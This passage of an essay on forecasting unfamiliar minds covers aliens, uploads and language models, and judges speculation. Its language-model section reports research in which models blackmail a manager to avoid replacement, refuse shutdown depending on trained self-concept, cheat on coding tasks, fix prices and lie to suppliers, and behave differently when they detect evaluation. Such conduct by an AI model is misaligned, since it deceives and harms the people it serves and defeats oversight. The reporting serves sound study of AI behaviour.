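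The case for objects, causes and goals is weaker than the case for arithmetic, because Minsky had no comparable experiment. We know these ideas mainly from human thought, which may make them look more inevitable than they are. He calls his arguments "very weak" and says they may apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still worry about survival and controlling their surroundings. Even if he is right, he has mostly predicted what aliens would understand, and aliens who understand arithmetic as we do could still be in conflict with us.

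### What natural selection can tell us

Evolution is a better guide to motives. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum and, separately, the biologist Samuel Levin and his colleagues have argued that natural selection would also shape complex life on other planets. If so, most evolved aliens should care about food and injury.

It does not follow that every evolved alien would fear death. A honeybee worker usually dies after stinging a mammal, and a female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. Biologists explain some sacrifices with Hamilton's rule, according to which a gene for helping relatives can spread if

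rB > C

where *C* is the cost to the helper's reproduction, *B* is the benefit to the relative's, and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings, *r* is 1/2, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For clones, *r* is 1, and any benefit greater than the cost is enough. Aliens who lived among their own clones might therefore give up their lives much more readily than we do, rather like the loyal groups of uploads that Shulman imagined. To predict how an alien feels about death, we would first want to know how its species reproduces.

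Biologists can also look for traits that evolved more than once on Earth, and the philosopher Russell Powell has studied which features of mind did. A favourite example is the octopus, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses, like us, have camera-like eyes, learn quickly and solve puzzles. Much of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms, which suggests that animals can have similar abilities without similar brains.

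Suppose a trait evolved three times on Earth, and that a similar planet would also produce it three times on average. If the origins are independent, the chance that it evolves there at least once is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 per cent. But the cases on Earth are not fully independent. Octopuses and humans, for example, inherited many of the same genes and similar nerve cells. The method also fails for traits that evolved only once, such as the ability to build telescopes, because only a species with abilities like ours would be asking the question, however unlikely those abilities were to evolve.

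### Aliens that are machines

The aliens we meet may not have evolved. In *Alien Minds* (2009), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that the civilizations we encounter will probably be forms of superintelligent AI. One reason to expect this is that machines might last much longer than their makers. A biological species might use radio for 200 years before being replaced by machines that last a million years. Someone who discovers that civilization at a random point during that time has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the biological species still in charge.

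Schneider is particularly interested in superintelligences whose design draws on biological minds, since these might keep some traits of the creatures that built them. To predict such a machine from its origins, we must first predict what its builders were like and then which of their traits it kept. If we are 80 per cent confident that the builders were curious, and think there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine inherited this, then the chance that it inherited their curiosity is only 40 per cent. A million years of redesign could make that chance much smaller. The arguments about instrumental goals would still apply, because they do not depend on who built the machine.

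### Exopsychology

A few psychologists have tried to make a discipline of such predictions, called *exopsychology*. It studies how extraterrestrials might think and behave, and how humans imagine them. Döbler and Carbon (2024), in *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs*, ask what must be true of any creatures whose technology astronomers could detect from light years away. The creatures must be able to survive, their environment must allow them to make things, and we must be able to recognize the results. Döbler and Carbon infer that such creatures would be skilled at manipulating their surroundings and would probably cooperate and pass on knowledge.

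A search for alien transmissions is more likely to find some kinds of mind than others. Suppose that of 1,000 intelligent species, 100 are social and 900 are solitary. If half of the social species build transmitters but only ten of the solitary ones do, 50 of the 60 species we could detect are social, even though most intelligent species are solitary.

Döbler and Carbon accept that we have to start from the human case, but they object to assuming that other species will do something merely because we did. In 1975 Michael Hart argued that if there were other civilizations, at least one would have colonized the galaxy, as humans have colonized much of the Earth. Since none has, he concluded that there are no others. Döbler and Carbon answer that "possibility is not probability". The desire to explore varies even among humans, and whether anyone acts on it depends partly on culture. They also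 warn that human history looks more inevitable in hindsight than it was.

They think that we cannot infer what extraterrestrials would want from us, or whether they would value our mental abilities. In their view, people invent the conquerors and saviours of science fiction because they find it hard to bear not knowing. This caution is sensible, although it leaves exopsychology with few claims about extraterrestrials themselves. We would already expect creatures with radio transmitters to be able to use tools and work together. Natural selection gives us some reason to expect that they also care about resources, but they might trade with us, rob us or ignore us.

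### Minds we could not interpret

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought there was a limit to how strange a mind could be. He argued that to interpret what someone says, we have to assume that most of her beliefs are true and fit together reasonably well. If we could not interpret a creature's noises this way at all, we would have no reason to think it was speaking. Anyone we can recognize as a speaker must therefore agree with us about many ordinary things.

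Davidson's argument may be right about which minds we could recognize, but it doesn't establish which minds exist. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, although humans wrote it. Davidson could reply that we would understand it with enough evidence, but a forecaster may not have enough evidence about aliens either. Döbler and Carbon allow for beings so strange that we would never notice anything meaningful in what they do. Yudkowsky reasonably objects to the claim that anything that thinks differently is "by definition" not a mind, since a machine that was dismantling the Sun would matter just as much whatever we called it. Davidson's argument also puts few limits on motives, since an alien could agree with us that rocks are hard and rain is wet and still want to drive us off the planet.

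Some writers on AI safety worry more about minds that we only seem to understand. When a friend mentions a coffee cup, we know what she means because we have a similar idea of one and connect it to similar ideas. An alien could learn to use our words correctly even if the thoughts behind them had a very different origin. We might then rely on its words to predict what it would do in a new situation, and be wrong.

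Suppose some alien traders have kept a thousand promises to us. This is good evidence that they will keep the next one if circumstances stay the same. But they may keep promises only to those who can punish them, and we would not discover this until we became powerless. A human trader might betray us too, but we would have some idea of when, because we know what would tempt us in their position. With the aliens, we would have only their record, which includes no cases where we were unable to punish them.

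This is a serious problem for predictions that rely on what a mind says about itself, but it matters less when something else limits what the mind can do. If the aliens need our uranium and can get it only by trading with us, they will probably keep trading, whatever they mean by a promise.

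## Language models: predictions made in advance and what was found

Researchers can check predictions about language models, which nobody can yet do for uploads or aliens. People predicted what artificial minds would be like long before anyone could talk to one, and researchers can now measure how these systems behave. They can also change what happens inside a model and see whether its behaviour changes.

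### Two forecasts

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about the space of possible minds implies a prediction that an AI would not have human emotions or motives by default. On Read the Sequences, he compares having a word for "AI" to having a word for everything that isn't a duck, and warns that people who imagine what they would do in an AI's place will generally get the wrong answer.

Hanson expected artificial minds to be more like ours. By 2018 he had accepted that a machine could in principle have any values, but he thought the first artificial minds would take over social roles that humans hold or once held. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument in which people design AIs to think roughly like humans so that the AIs fit into human jobs. Hanson also expected laws and social pressure to restrain AIs much as they restrain us.

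Carlsmith finds this under-argued. For example, an accountant has to be accurate and polite, but someone could be accurate and polite out of kindness, ambition or fear. He also doubts that laws protecting humans would keep working if AIs held most of the power.

Yudkowsky was writing about which minds are possible and Hanson about which minds people would build, so both could be right. Language models acquired human traits through human writing, a route that neither argument relies on.

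### From human writing to one character

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict how an enormous number of texts continue. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model that can tell them apart will predict their letters better. In *post-training*, developers give the model conversations between a user and an assistant and adjust it to make helpful and accurate replies more likely.

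Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say that others had the idea before them. Their account predicts that training a model to give a certain answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer.

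In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) P(c)

Here *c* is a character, *x* is a request and *y* is the reply in the training example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is an honest programmer with probability 99 per cent and a malicious one with probability 1 per cent. The honest one writes code with a hidden security hole 1 per cent of the time, and the malicious one 50 per cent of the time. After one example of such code, the probability of malice is 34 per cent. After two it is 96 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have written it, and the examples would tell us almost nothing. (Marks and colleagues think this strict form is somewhat too strong.)

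In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to generate text expressing a wish to harm humans or take over the world. When other researchers made the requests ask explicitly for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect. In a related experiment, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

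Researchers have also found part of the cause inside a model. Marks and colleagues describe a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, in which one pattern of internal activity controlled the harmful behaviour more strongly than any other. Strengthening or weakening this pattern made the behaviour more or less common. The same pattern responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

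These results support the persona account, but they also show that models inherit traits from what people write, which can differ from what people are like. Most real programmers who leave a security hole are careless or in a hurry, and very few want to rule the world. A model that links security holes with wanting to rule the world has learned something closer to how villains behave in stories. A forecaster who relies on the persona account should study fiction and online arguments as well as psychology.

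Stories about AI also influence what language models write. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued the text with making paperclips as the goal. Writers on AI risk have long used paperclip-making as their standard example of a goal that could lead a machine to destroy us. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal.

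### Whether there is anything behind the character

If the persona account were complete, someone who understood the Assistant's character would never be surprised by its behaviour. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the account is complete and describe several rival views.

On one view, the underlying model has alien aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as this is useful. Supporters of this view call the model a *shoggoth*, after a monster in horror fiction. On the opposite view, the model resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. An intermediate view is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For instance, if a company rewarded a model for keeping users talking, the model might learn to switch to whichever character a user found most engaging, even if no character aimed to keep anyone talking.

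One experiment counts against the pure operating-system view. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to toss a coin and set it a harmless probability problem if the coin lands heads, or have it calculate how best to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The text stopped just before the user announced the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time, although the user was speaking, not the Assistant. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas the same model before post-training usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent.

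Another observation is evidence against the shoggoth view. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual conversation format, it produced the technical text that would surround those words in a programmer's file. A model with hidden aims might have shown signs of them when it was not playing the Assistant, but Claude only continued the document. Marks and colleagues say that none of this evidence settles the matter, and that each view can explain the coin toss.

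Some behaviour doesn't look like any human character. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues blame such errors on the model's limited abilities. Similarly, a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong.

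That may be true of these mistakes, but a theory is hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts as success and inhuman behaviour counts as bad acting. Marks and colleagues do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a hidden message, would count against their theory.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a debate over whether language models have human-like abilities or only match shallow patterns. The answer matters for prediction because a shallow imitation of humans should fail in situations unlike anything in the training text.

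### Emotions that change choices

The best evidence against mere surface imitation concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result for each emotion is an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity that goes with that emotion in particular.

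The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking some Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew stronger and the "calm" vector weaker.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Next, they *steered* the model by adding a vector to its internal activations while it read about some of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity that had won half its contests against a rival would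 now win about 77 per cent of them with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

Emotions play this kind of role in human choices, and Sofroniew and colleagues call the phenomenon *functional emotions*. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

A man who has just had bad news stays upset while he writes a cheerful birthday card, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting state in the model's activity. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including the emotions of characters in a story, although the model can use earlier text to infer how the Assistant should feel. So we should be careful about predicting grudges or moods. Visible emotion is also an unreliable guide. When researchers added the "desperate" vector, the model cheated more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning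 seemed calm.

All of this evidence comes from one model, studied by the company that sells it. The researchers also used stories to find the vectors, so the vectors represent the model's concepts of emotions, which need not work as emotions do in a brain. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether these computations can teach us about biological brains. Inferring from brains to models is equally uncertain. What people write about fear is likely to carry over to a model, but fear's effects on sleep or digestion are unlikely to.

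### What counts as one model's life

Earlier predictions about long-lived minds depended on how much life a mind expects to have left. For a language model, it isn't clear what counts as a life. Training produces a set of numbers called *weights*. A company can use the same weights for thousands of short conversations at once, and it may later replace the model with a successor.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the philosopher David Chalmers's candidates for what we talk to when we use a chatbot: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, or a "thread" that continues through a conversation while different machines take turns. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers virtual entities tied to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a virtual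 instance to an Amazon shopping cart. Computers around the world maintain the cart, but the shopper can rely on it as a single thing.

If Chalmers is right, each conversation involves a different individual, which usually lasts minutes or hours. Shanahan points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) that one could copy such a self, like a piece of text or a computer program, and alter each copy differently, whereas doing this to a human would violate the person's integrity.

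*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) is more sceptical that there is a lasting individual. A chatbot may say that yesterday's conversation changed it, but much of this continuity comes from the software around the model, which stores the earlier conversation and feeds it back in.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Pando might count as 47,000 trees to someone felling a single trunk and as one tree to someone studying inheritance.

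Chalmers's question matters for prediction if a model's behaviour depends on how its text describes it, though Congdon thinks the question reaches a dead end. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds asked what a chatbot that talked about self-preservation would try to preserve. They expected each character that a model plays to have its own theory of what it is, drawn from the conversation and from technical writing in the training text. Different characters might try to protect different things, such as the process that runs all current conversations.

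### Telling models what they are

Three years later, in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" means. One version of the dialogues taught the model that it was its weights and would end when no copy of them existed. Other versions taught it that it was the running process, its whole family of models, its goal, or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values and did not mention consciousness.

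Hao and Ho then described situations to the models and asked them to choose what should happen. In one set, a maintainer proposed ending one of the five things while keeping the other four. In another, the maintainer proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to either an identical copy or an unrelated system. The table shows averages over the five models.

| What the model learned that it is | Change in how often it refused to end that thing | Accepted replacement by an identical copy | Accepted replacement by an unrelated system |
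|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | – | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | +45 points | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Its family of models | +27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% |

The models did not become more protective in general. When the maintainer proposed ending something other than what a model had learned it was, refusals fell in 14 of 20 cases.

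A model that identifies with its weights mostly accepts being shut down, since it loses nothing if the same weights run elsewhere, while a model that identifies with the running process nearly always refuses. Some of Hanson's uploads take the first attitude toward their short-lived copies. A few sentences repeated in training can change what a language model treats as its own end, so we can't work out its time horizon just from how long its hardware or its conversations last.

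The models answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations and had no chance to act. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. But the same pattern appeared in models from several developers, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

### Imitation or instrumental goals

Other tests have given models an apparent opportunity to act. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes one in which a model works as an email assistant for a fictional company. The model learns that the company is about to replace it and that the manager in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios, but the released version rarely does.

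Such behaviour has two obvious explanations. The model may have worked out that it can't achieve its goals if it is replaced, as the theory of instrumental goals suggests. Or it may be imitating humans, who usually do not want to die, and fictional machines, which often resist being switched off.

Several findings favour imitation. Steering the early version with the "desperate" vector increased blackmail and steering it with the "calm" vector reduced it, though neither changed how useful survival would be for the model's goals. Hao and Ho's results are also hard to explain by instrumental reasoning alone. A mind that wanted to survive in order to pursue its goal should protect that goal whatever it thinks "I" refers to, but the models mainly became more protective of whatever they had learned to call themselves. They also became more willing to approve copies of themselves that served no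 purpose. Versions that could exist in several places at once approved such a copy 42 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the untrained models.

Marks and colleagues report that when Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AIs behaving badly to a model's pre-training text, the resulting assistant behaved worse, and that descriptions of AIs behaving well had the opposite effect. Kulveit warns in *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology* that human ideas about AI selves can become self-fulfilling in this way. This also makes old forecasts harder to score, because a 2008 prediction that machines would resist being switched off may have been part of the text from which a later machine learned to do so.

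The two explanations can both be true, since people also reason about means and ends. When told to maximize profit in a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied to suppliers. It may have been imitating a ruthless manager, but such a manager would also do these things to make money.

An experiment could better separate instrumental reasoning from imitation by varying two things independently. In half of the runs, the model would learn that another system will finish its task if it is shut down, so a mind that values survival only as a means would have much less reason to resist. Within each half, some runs would deliver the news of the shutdown in a dull maintenance notice and an equal number in a tense email exchange with the same facts. Instrumental reasoning would be the better explanation if resistance depended mainly on whether another system would finish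 the task, and imitation would be if it depended mainly on how the news was written.

Researchers would also have to make sure the model did not recognize the test. Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it writes code in a particular style only during evaluations. The model then used that style when it could infer that someone was evaluating it. A low rate of blackmail in a test could therefore mean that a model is harmless, or that it behaves differently when it detects a test.

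### Scoring the forecasts

| Prediction | What researchers have found | Score for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: artificial minds will not have human emotions by default | Emotion concepts learned from human text change a model's choices, though it seems to have no lasting mood. | Mostly wrong about behaviour |
| Yudkowsky: imagining yourself in an AI's place will mislead you | This works quite well for the effects of narrow training, but poorly for arithmetic mistakes and for attitudes to being copied. | Partly right |
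| Yudkowsky: AIs are not one natural kind | The models in these experiments all learned from human text, so they are a poor sample of AIs. | Not tested |
| Hanson: AIs will think and act roughly like humans | Models express human-like emotions and extend character traits in ways that people recognize. | Mostly right so far |
| Hanson: this will happen because they take human roles | Human text supplied the characters, and the assistant's role determined which one developers selected. | Partly right |
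| Hanson: law and social pressure will restrain them | The experiments do not test this. | Open |

Marks and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues, who found that a model's internal representation of the Assistant is close to its representations of helpful human professionals. A similar pattern already exists before post-training. Developers wanted something that could do a professional's job, and the resulting character resembles a professional, much as Hanson expected.

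Yudkowsky could fairly reply that "by default" meant a machine built without human material. He also advised people to predict a mind from what it is made of. Someone who knew in 2008 that engineers would train machines on human writing could have followed this advice and expected human-like emotions. His mistake, if he made one, was to treat human-like minds as an unlikely result of AI research.

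Hanson argued that because AIs would resemble humans, they would be no more dangerous than future humans. His success in predicting the resemblance is also limited reassurance, because fixing prices and blackmailing a manager are things humans do too. Carlsmith's objection still stands, since a system can fit a human job without having motives we would want it to have.

Both forecasts were also vague enough that people could disagree about how accurate they were. A prediction of how often a model would refuse to be replaced by a copy would have been much easier to check.

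### Systems that learn less from people

The persona account works because pre-training comes first and uses so much human text. Some networks, however, have learned to play chess and Go better than any human by playing against themselves, without training on human games. Such a network has no character for post-training to select, and we would not predict its next move by asking how a person would feel.

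Future language models may move in that direction as developers expand post-training, which increasingly rewards models for completing tasks by whatever method works. Evidence on how much models already learn this way is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their pre-training text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. In a third, under 1 per cent of the internal features researchers identified appeared only in the post-trained model. Post-training grew considerably during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that their account had become worse at predicting behaviour, though they call this an intuitive judgement.

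They expect the account to be weakest for systems that do very unfamiliar work, such as reading industrial sensors or running machinery in hundreds of factories at once, because human writing contains no character who has done this.

Later models learn from text about earlier chatbots, which could help to preserve a familiar character. But repeated copying can also change that character. If each generation kept 90 per cent of what was human in the last one, about 35 per cent would be left after ten generations. Nobody knows the real rate, or whether developers would notice the loss if the assistant still sounded polite.

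## Telling informative speculation from baseless speculation

Researchers could score Yudkowsky's and Hanson's forecasts only once language models existed. Until we meet the other minds, we can judge forecasts about them only by how people made them. Some philosophers think people should spend far less time on such forecasts.

### When "if" turns into "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accuses writers on human enhancement of misleading readers by starting a sentence with a technology that might be possible and ending it with a consequence that demands attention now. The reader then stops asking whether the technology will ever arrive. In one of his examples, it is reasonable to say that if we could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but it doesn't follow that people who doubt today's research on ageing are complicit in murder.

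Extrapolation makes the slide easier. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and according to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring them close to the speed of speech by 2020. But that phrase is ambiguous. If the devices' speed rose by the same amount every year, they would reach about 170 bits a minute by 2020, or some 20 letters. If they became 20 times faster every four years, they would reach 1.4 million bits a minute. Speech falls in between, at several thousand. As with the personality curves that agree up to age 80 and then diverge, we can't tell from the data which projection to use.

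Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce and that discussing remote possibilities uses it up. While people discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, which can change a patient's movements and mood as soon as it is switched on.

*Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, describes a case that fits this complaint. In 1986 Eric Drexler, who popularized the idea of nanotechnology, wrote about tiny self-copying machines that might turn the world into "grey goo". The image dominated public discussion for years, although Drexler later accepted that manufacturing at this scale does not need self-copying machines. King and colleagues think the image probably distracted ethicists from duller questions, such as whether nanoparticles are toxic.

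King and colleagues also describe speculation that helped. In 1999 the geneticist Francis Collins imagined a patient in 2010 whose doctor would use many genetic tests to prescribe preventive drugs. Medicine was nowhere near this by 2010. But the Human Genome Project had set aside 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and insurers might use genetic information. King and colleagues think this early work led to better guidelines and laws.

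Defenders of speculative ethics reply that we should put our attention where it does the most good, which depends on how much is at stake as well as on likelihood. By this reasoning, a 1 per cent chance of a disaster deserves as much attention as a certain harm one hundredth the size, if thinking early about either would help equally. If ethicists refused to discuss anything uncertain, scientists would have no guidance while they could still change course. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, similarly warn that judging all of bioethics by its impact may limit speculative work too much.

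The reply is right about priorities, but it depends on a probability, which is easy to make up. If the true probability is one in a million rather than 1 per cent, the disaster deserves a ten-thousandth of the attention. Unlikely scenarios can be worth discussing, but we still have to find out which ones.

Nordmann's own judgment of what was too remote to consider has not held up well. He criticized Bostrom for arguing in 2006 that nobody could rule out human-level artificial intelligence by 2050, and that people should therefore consider the possibility. Nordmann was right that failing to rule something out does not make it likely, but it was still worthwhile to start thinking about AI in 2006.

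He also makes a more radical claim, that we cannot imagine ourselves as anything other than we are. For instance, he says we cannot tell whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and he wonders whether a crowd of them would start beating each other up. This limit on our imagination may be a good reason not to call the crowd an improvement. But to predict whether they would fight, we would need evidence about how people with such dispositions treat each other, and we could use that evidence without being able to imagine life as one of them.

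### What speculation is for

Nordmann does accept some uses of far-fetched scenarios. For example, philosophers can learn from the story of a brain in a vat without believing it. Other philosophers have asked more generally when speculation helps scientists.

In a 2018 book, Peter Achinstein says that a person speculates when she introduces an assumption without knowing of evidence for it. Schindler's review, *Speculation*, explains that Achinstein rejects three rules about when scientists may speculate. Newton said they should not speculate at all, but he broke this rule himself. Paul Feyerabend let them speculate without limit. Karl Popper let them speculate as long as they tested their ideas, but did not say when. Metapsychology's review adds that "test!" is also vague about how much a test is worth compared with other uses of the same resources. Because uploads do not exist yet, Popper's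 rule could rule out every claim about them or none, depending on how long we are willing to wait for a test.

Achinstein thinks the right standards for speculation depend on the speculator's aims and knowledge. Schindler fairly objects that Achinstein never makes these standards clear. He also objects that, by Achinstein's definition, someone who has never heard of the evidence for climate change would be speculating about it, when that person is merely ignorant. Similarly, a critic who calls every claim about long-lived people baseless may not know that psychologists have already changed how much time people imagine they have left and observed that their choices changed as well.

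In *Science & Speculation*, Currie (2021) suggests judging a speculation by what it is for. A speculation can open up a new area of research, help someone design an experiment, show that something is possible, or connect things we already know. Suppose a group of animals disappears from the fossil record just as grassland replaces forest. A palaeontologist might guess that the animals could not cope with the change. This guess connects two known events and gives researchers something to check next, such as whether the animals ate leaves or grass. In earlier work with Kim Sterelny, Currie called speculation idle when it cannot direct further inquiry.

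Some speculation about artificial minds has been productive in this sense. For example, Hao and Ho tested in experiments much the same idea about chatbots and self-preservation that Shanahan and his co-authors had suggested three years earlier.

Speculation can also just repeat what people already believe. Currie discusses a Smithsonian display of a *Tyrannosaurus* fighting a *Triceratops*. Derek Turner criticizes the display, saying there is no evidence that such fights happened and that it reflects our own liking for one-on-one combat. Predictions that aliens will arrive as conquerors may come partly from the same taste.

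A productive guess can still be false. Currie thinks it is fair to complain when someone presents a guess as well supported though it is only useful for research. A psychologist choosing an experiment can ask whether an idea is fruitful, but someone about to rely on the idea also has to ask how likely it is to be true.

### The forecasting record

One way to judge how far to trust a forecast is to look at how similar ones turned out. Hanson thinks the record is encouraging. In passages that Alexander quotes at Slate Star Codex, Hanson cites a collection of a thousand technology forecasts that were significantly better than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. He also mentions *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book that a later review found to be 80 per cent correct about computers and communications and 50 per cent correct about other technology.

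Hanson's only example of a forecast a century ahead is a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins. Hanson thinks Watkins did a good job, but Alexander went through the 28 predictions and found only eight that were even somewhat correct. Watkins was usually right when he predicted technology slightly beyond what already existed, such as telephones that could call anywhere in the world. But he also predicted that strawberries would be as large as apples and that people would regard anyone who could not walk ten miles as a weakling.

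Watkins thought English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander points out that Hanson often reasons similarly, assuming that competition will push people towards the best arrangements. This parallel is more useful than the overall score because it identifies a kind of inference that has failed before. An upload economy might be more competitive than the English alphabet, but a forecaster who relies on efficiency should explain what would force people to adopt the more efficient arrangement.

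Alexander also notes that the other successes were mostly simple numerical estimates over 10 to 30 years. Hardly any of these forecasts are about what an unfamiliar mind would want or fear, and someone who predicts battery prices well may not be able to predict that.

Hanson expects the analysis in his book to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 per cent overall. If we treat both figures as exact and assume the analysis would be useless if the assumptions failed, the figures imply that he gives the assumptions about a one in three chance of holding. If the analysis would still be useful for 5 per cent of situations when the assumptions fail, the implied chance is one in five.

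These odds are modest for a book so detailed that it spends two pages on how uploads might swear. Nobody can score them, because Hanson does not say what counts as a situation or as useful. He could fix this by choosing a hundred questions about the future and predicting that readers of his book would answer them better than other people.

### The cost of detail

A detailed scenario is less likely to be entirely right than any of its parts. If it makes ten independent claims, each 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Readers may not notice this, because a detailed story often seems more believable than a vague one.

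But few people need the whole scenario to be true. On average, eight of the ten claims will be right, and the chance that at least seven are is 88 per cent. A reader interested in only one claim still has an 80 per cent chance that it is right, though this falls to 51 per cent if her decision depends on three claims all being right.

Claims in the same scenario are seldom independent. If ten claims all follow from the assumption that uploads are faithful, and this assumption is 80 per cent likely to be true, then there is an 80 per cent chance that all ten are true and a 20 per cent chance that the argument for all ten fails. One therefore has to check which assumptions a claim depends on before using it.

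Hanson claims, in a passage also quoted at Slate Star Codex, that people's mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent for each minute of rest. He infers that workers need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day, and that many uploads will do tasks that last about an hour. Uploads would need this rest if they tire as their originals did and nobody has edited this out. That conclusion does not depend on Hanson's views about wages, romance or economic growth, so someone could accept it and reject most of the book.

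### How sceptical to be of a fantastic claim

Caplan is most sceptical of Hanson's prediction in the book that an economy of uploads could double every month, or even faster. He says at Econlib that almost all fantastic claims are false, so we should give this one a probability near zero until we see overwhelming evidence. He accepts that there might be a 1 per cent chance of uploads within a century. But even if they arrive, he thinks one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance that they would make the world economy double every month.

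Bayes' rule shows how much evidence he is asking for:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If Hanson's argument is ten times more likely to look convincing when its conclusion is true, it raises a one-in-a-million chance to one in 100,000. To make the claim as likely as not, he would need a ratio of about a million.

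Hanson replies that a sceptic could have used the same reasoning to rule out earlier jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, when people also faced obstacles and eventually overcame them. He suspects that Caplan's prior comes from intuition, and that in 1900 Caplan would have given similarly low odds to space flight. Caplan answers that predicting an invention is very different from predicting that it will quickly transform society. He adds that monthly doubling would mean overcoming one bottleneck after another at an accelerating rate.

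We can estimate a rough prior from history. Farming and industry are two jumps in economic growth in about 12,000 years, or one every 60 centuries, so the chance of another in any given century might be between 1 and 2 per cent, before considering uploads. Two cases are a very small sample, and neither led to anything like monthly doubling, which would be about 180 times as fast as today's growth. Hanson's claim should therefore start with a low probability, and he needs better evidence than he has given. But a probability of one in a million is hard to defend, because nobody has made enough forecasts of this kind to know that they are wrong only once in a million times.

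How fantastic a claim sounds also depends on what we assume. "A computer will be afraid of spiders" sounds absurd, but "If a computer model behaves as Bob's brain would, and Bob is afraid of spiders, the model will avoid them" is almost true by definition. Caplan's scepticism may be a good reason to doubt that anyone will build the model, but not to doubt how it would behave if someone did.

### Abstract ideas and good stories

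Hanson included so much detail to avoid treating the future too abstractly. Psychologists who work on *construal level theory* argue that people think about distant things in more abstract terms than nearby ones. Thinking about next Tuesday reminds us of a dentist's appointment, while thinking about the year 3000 is more likely to bring to mind freedom, tyranny or the triumph of reason. Hanson hoped his book would read like a history text or a business casebook.

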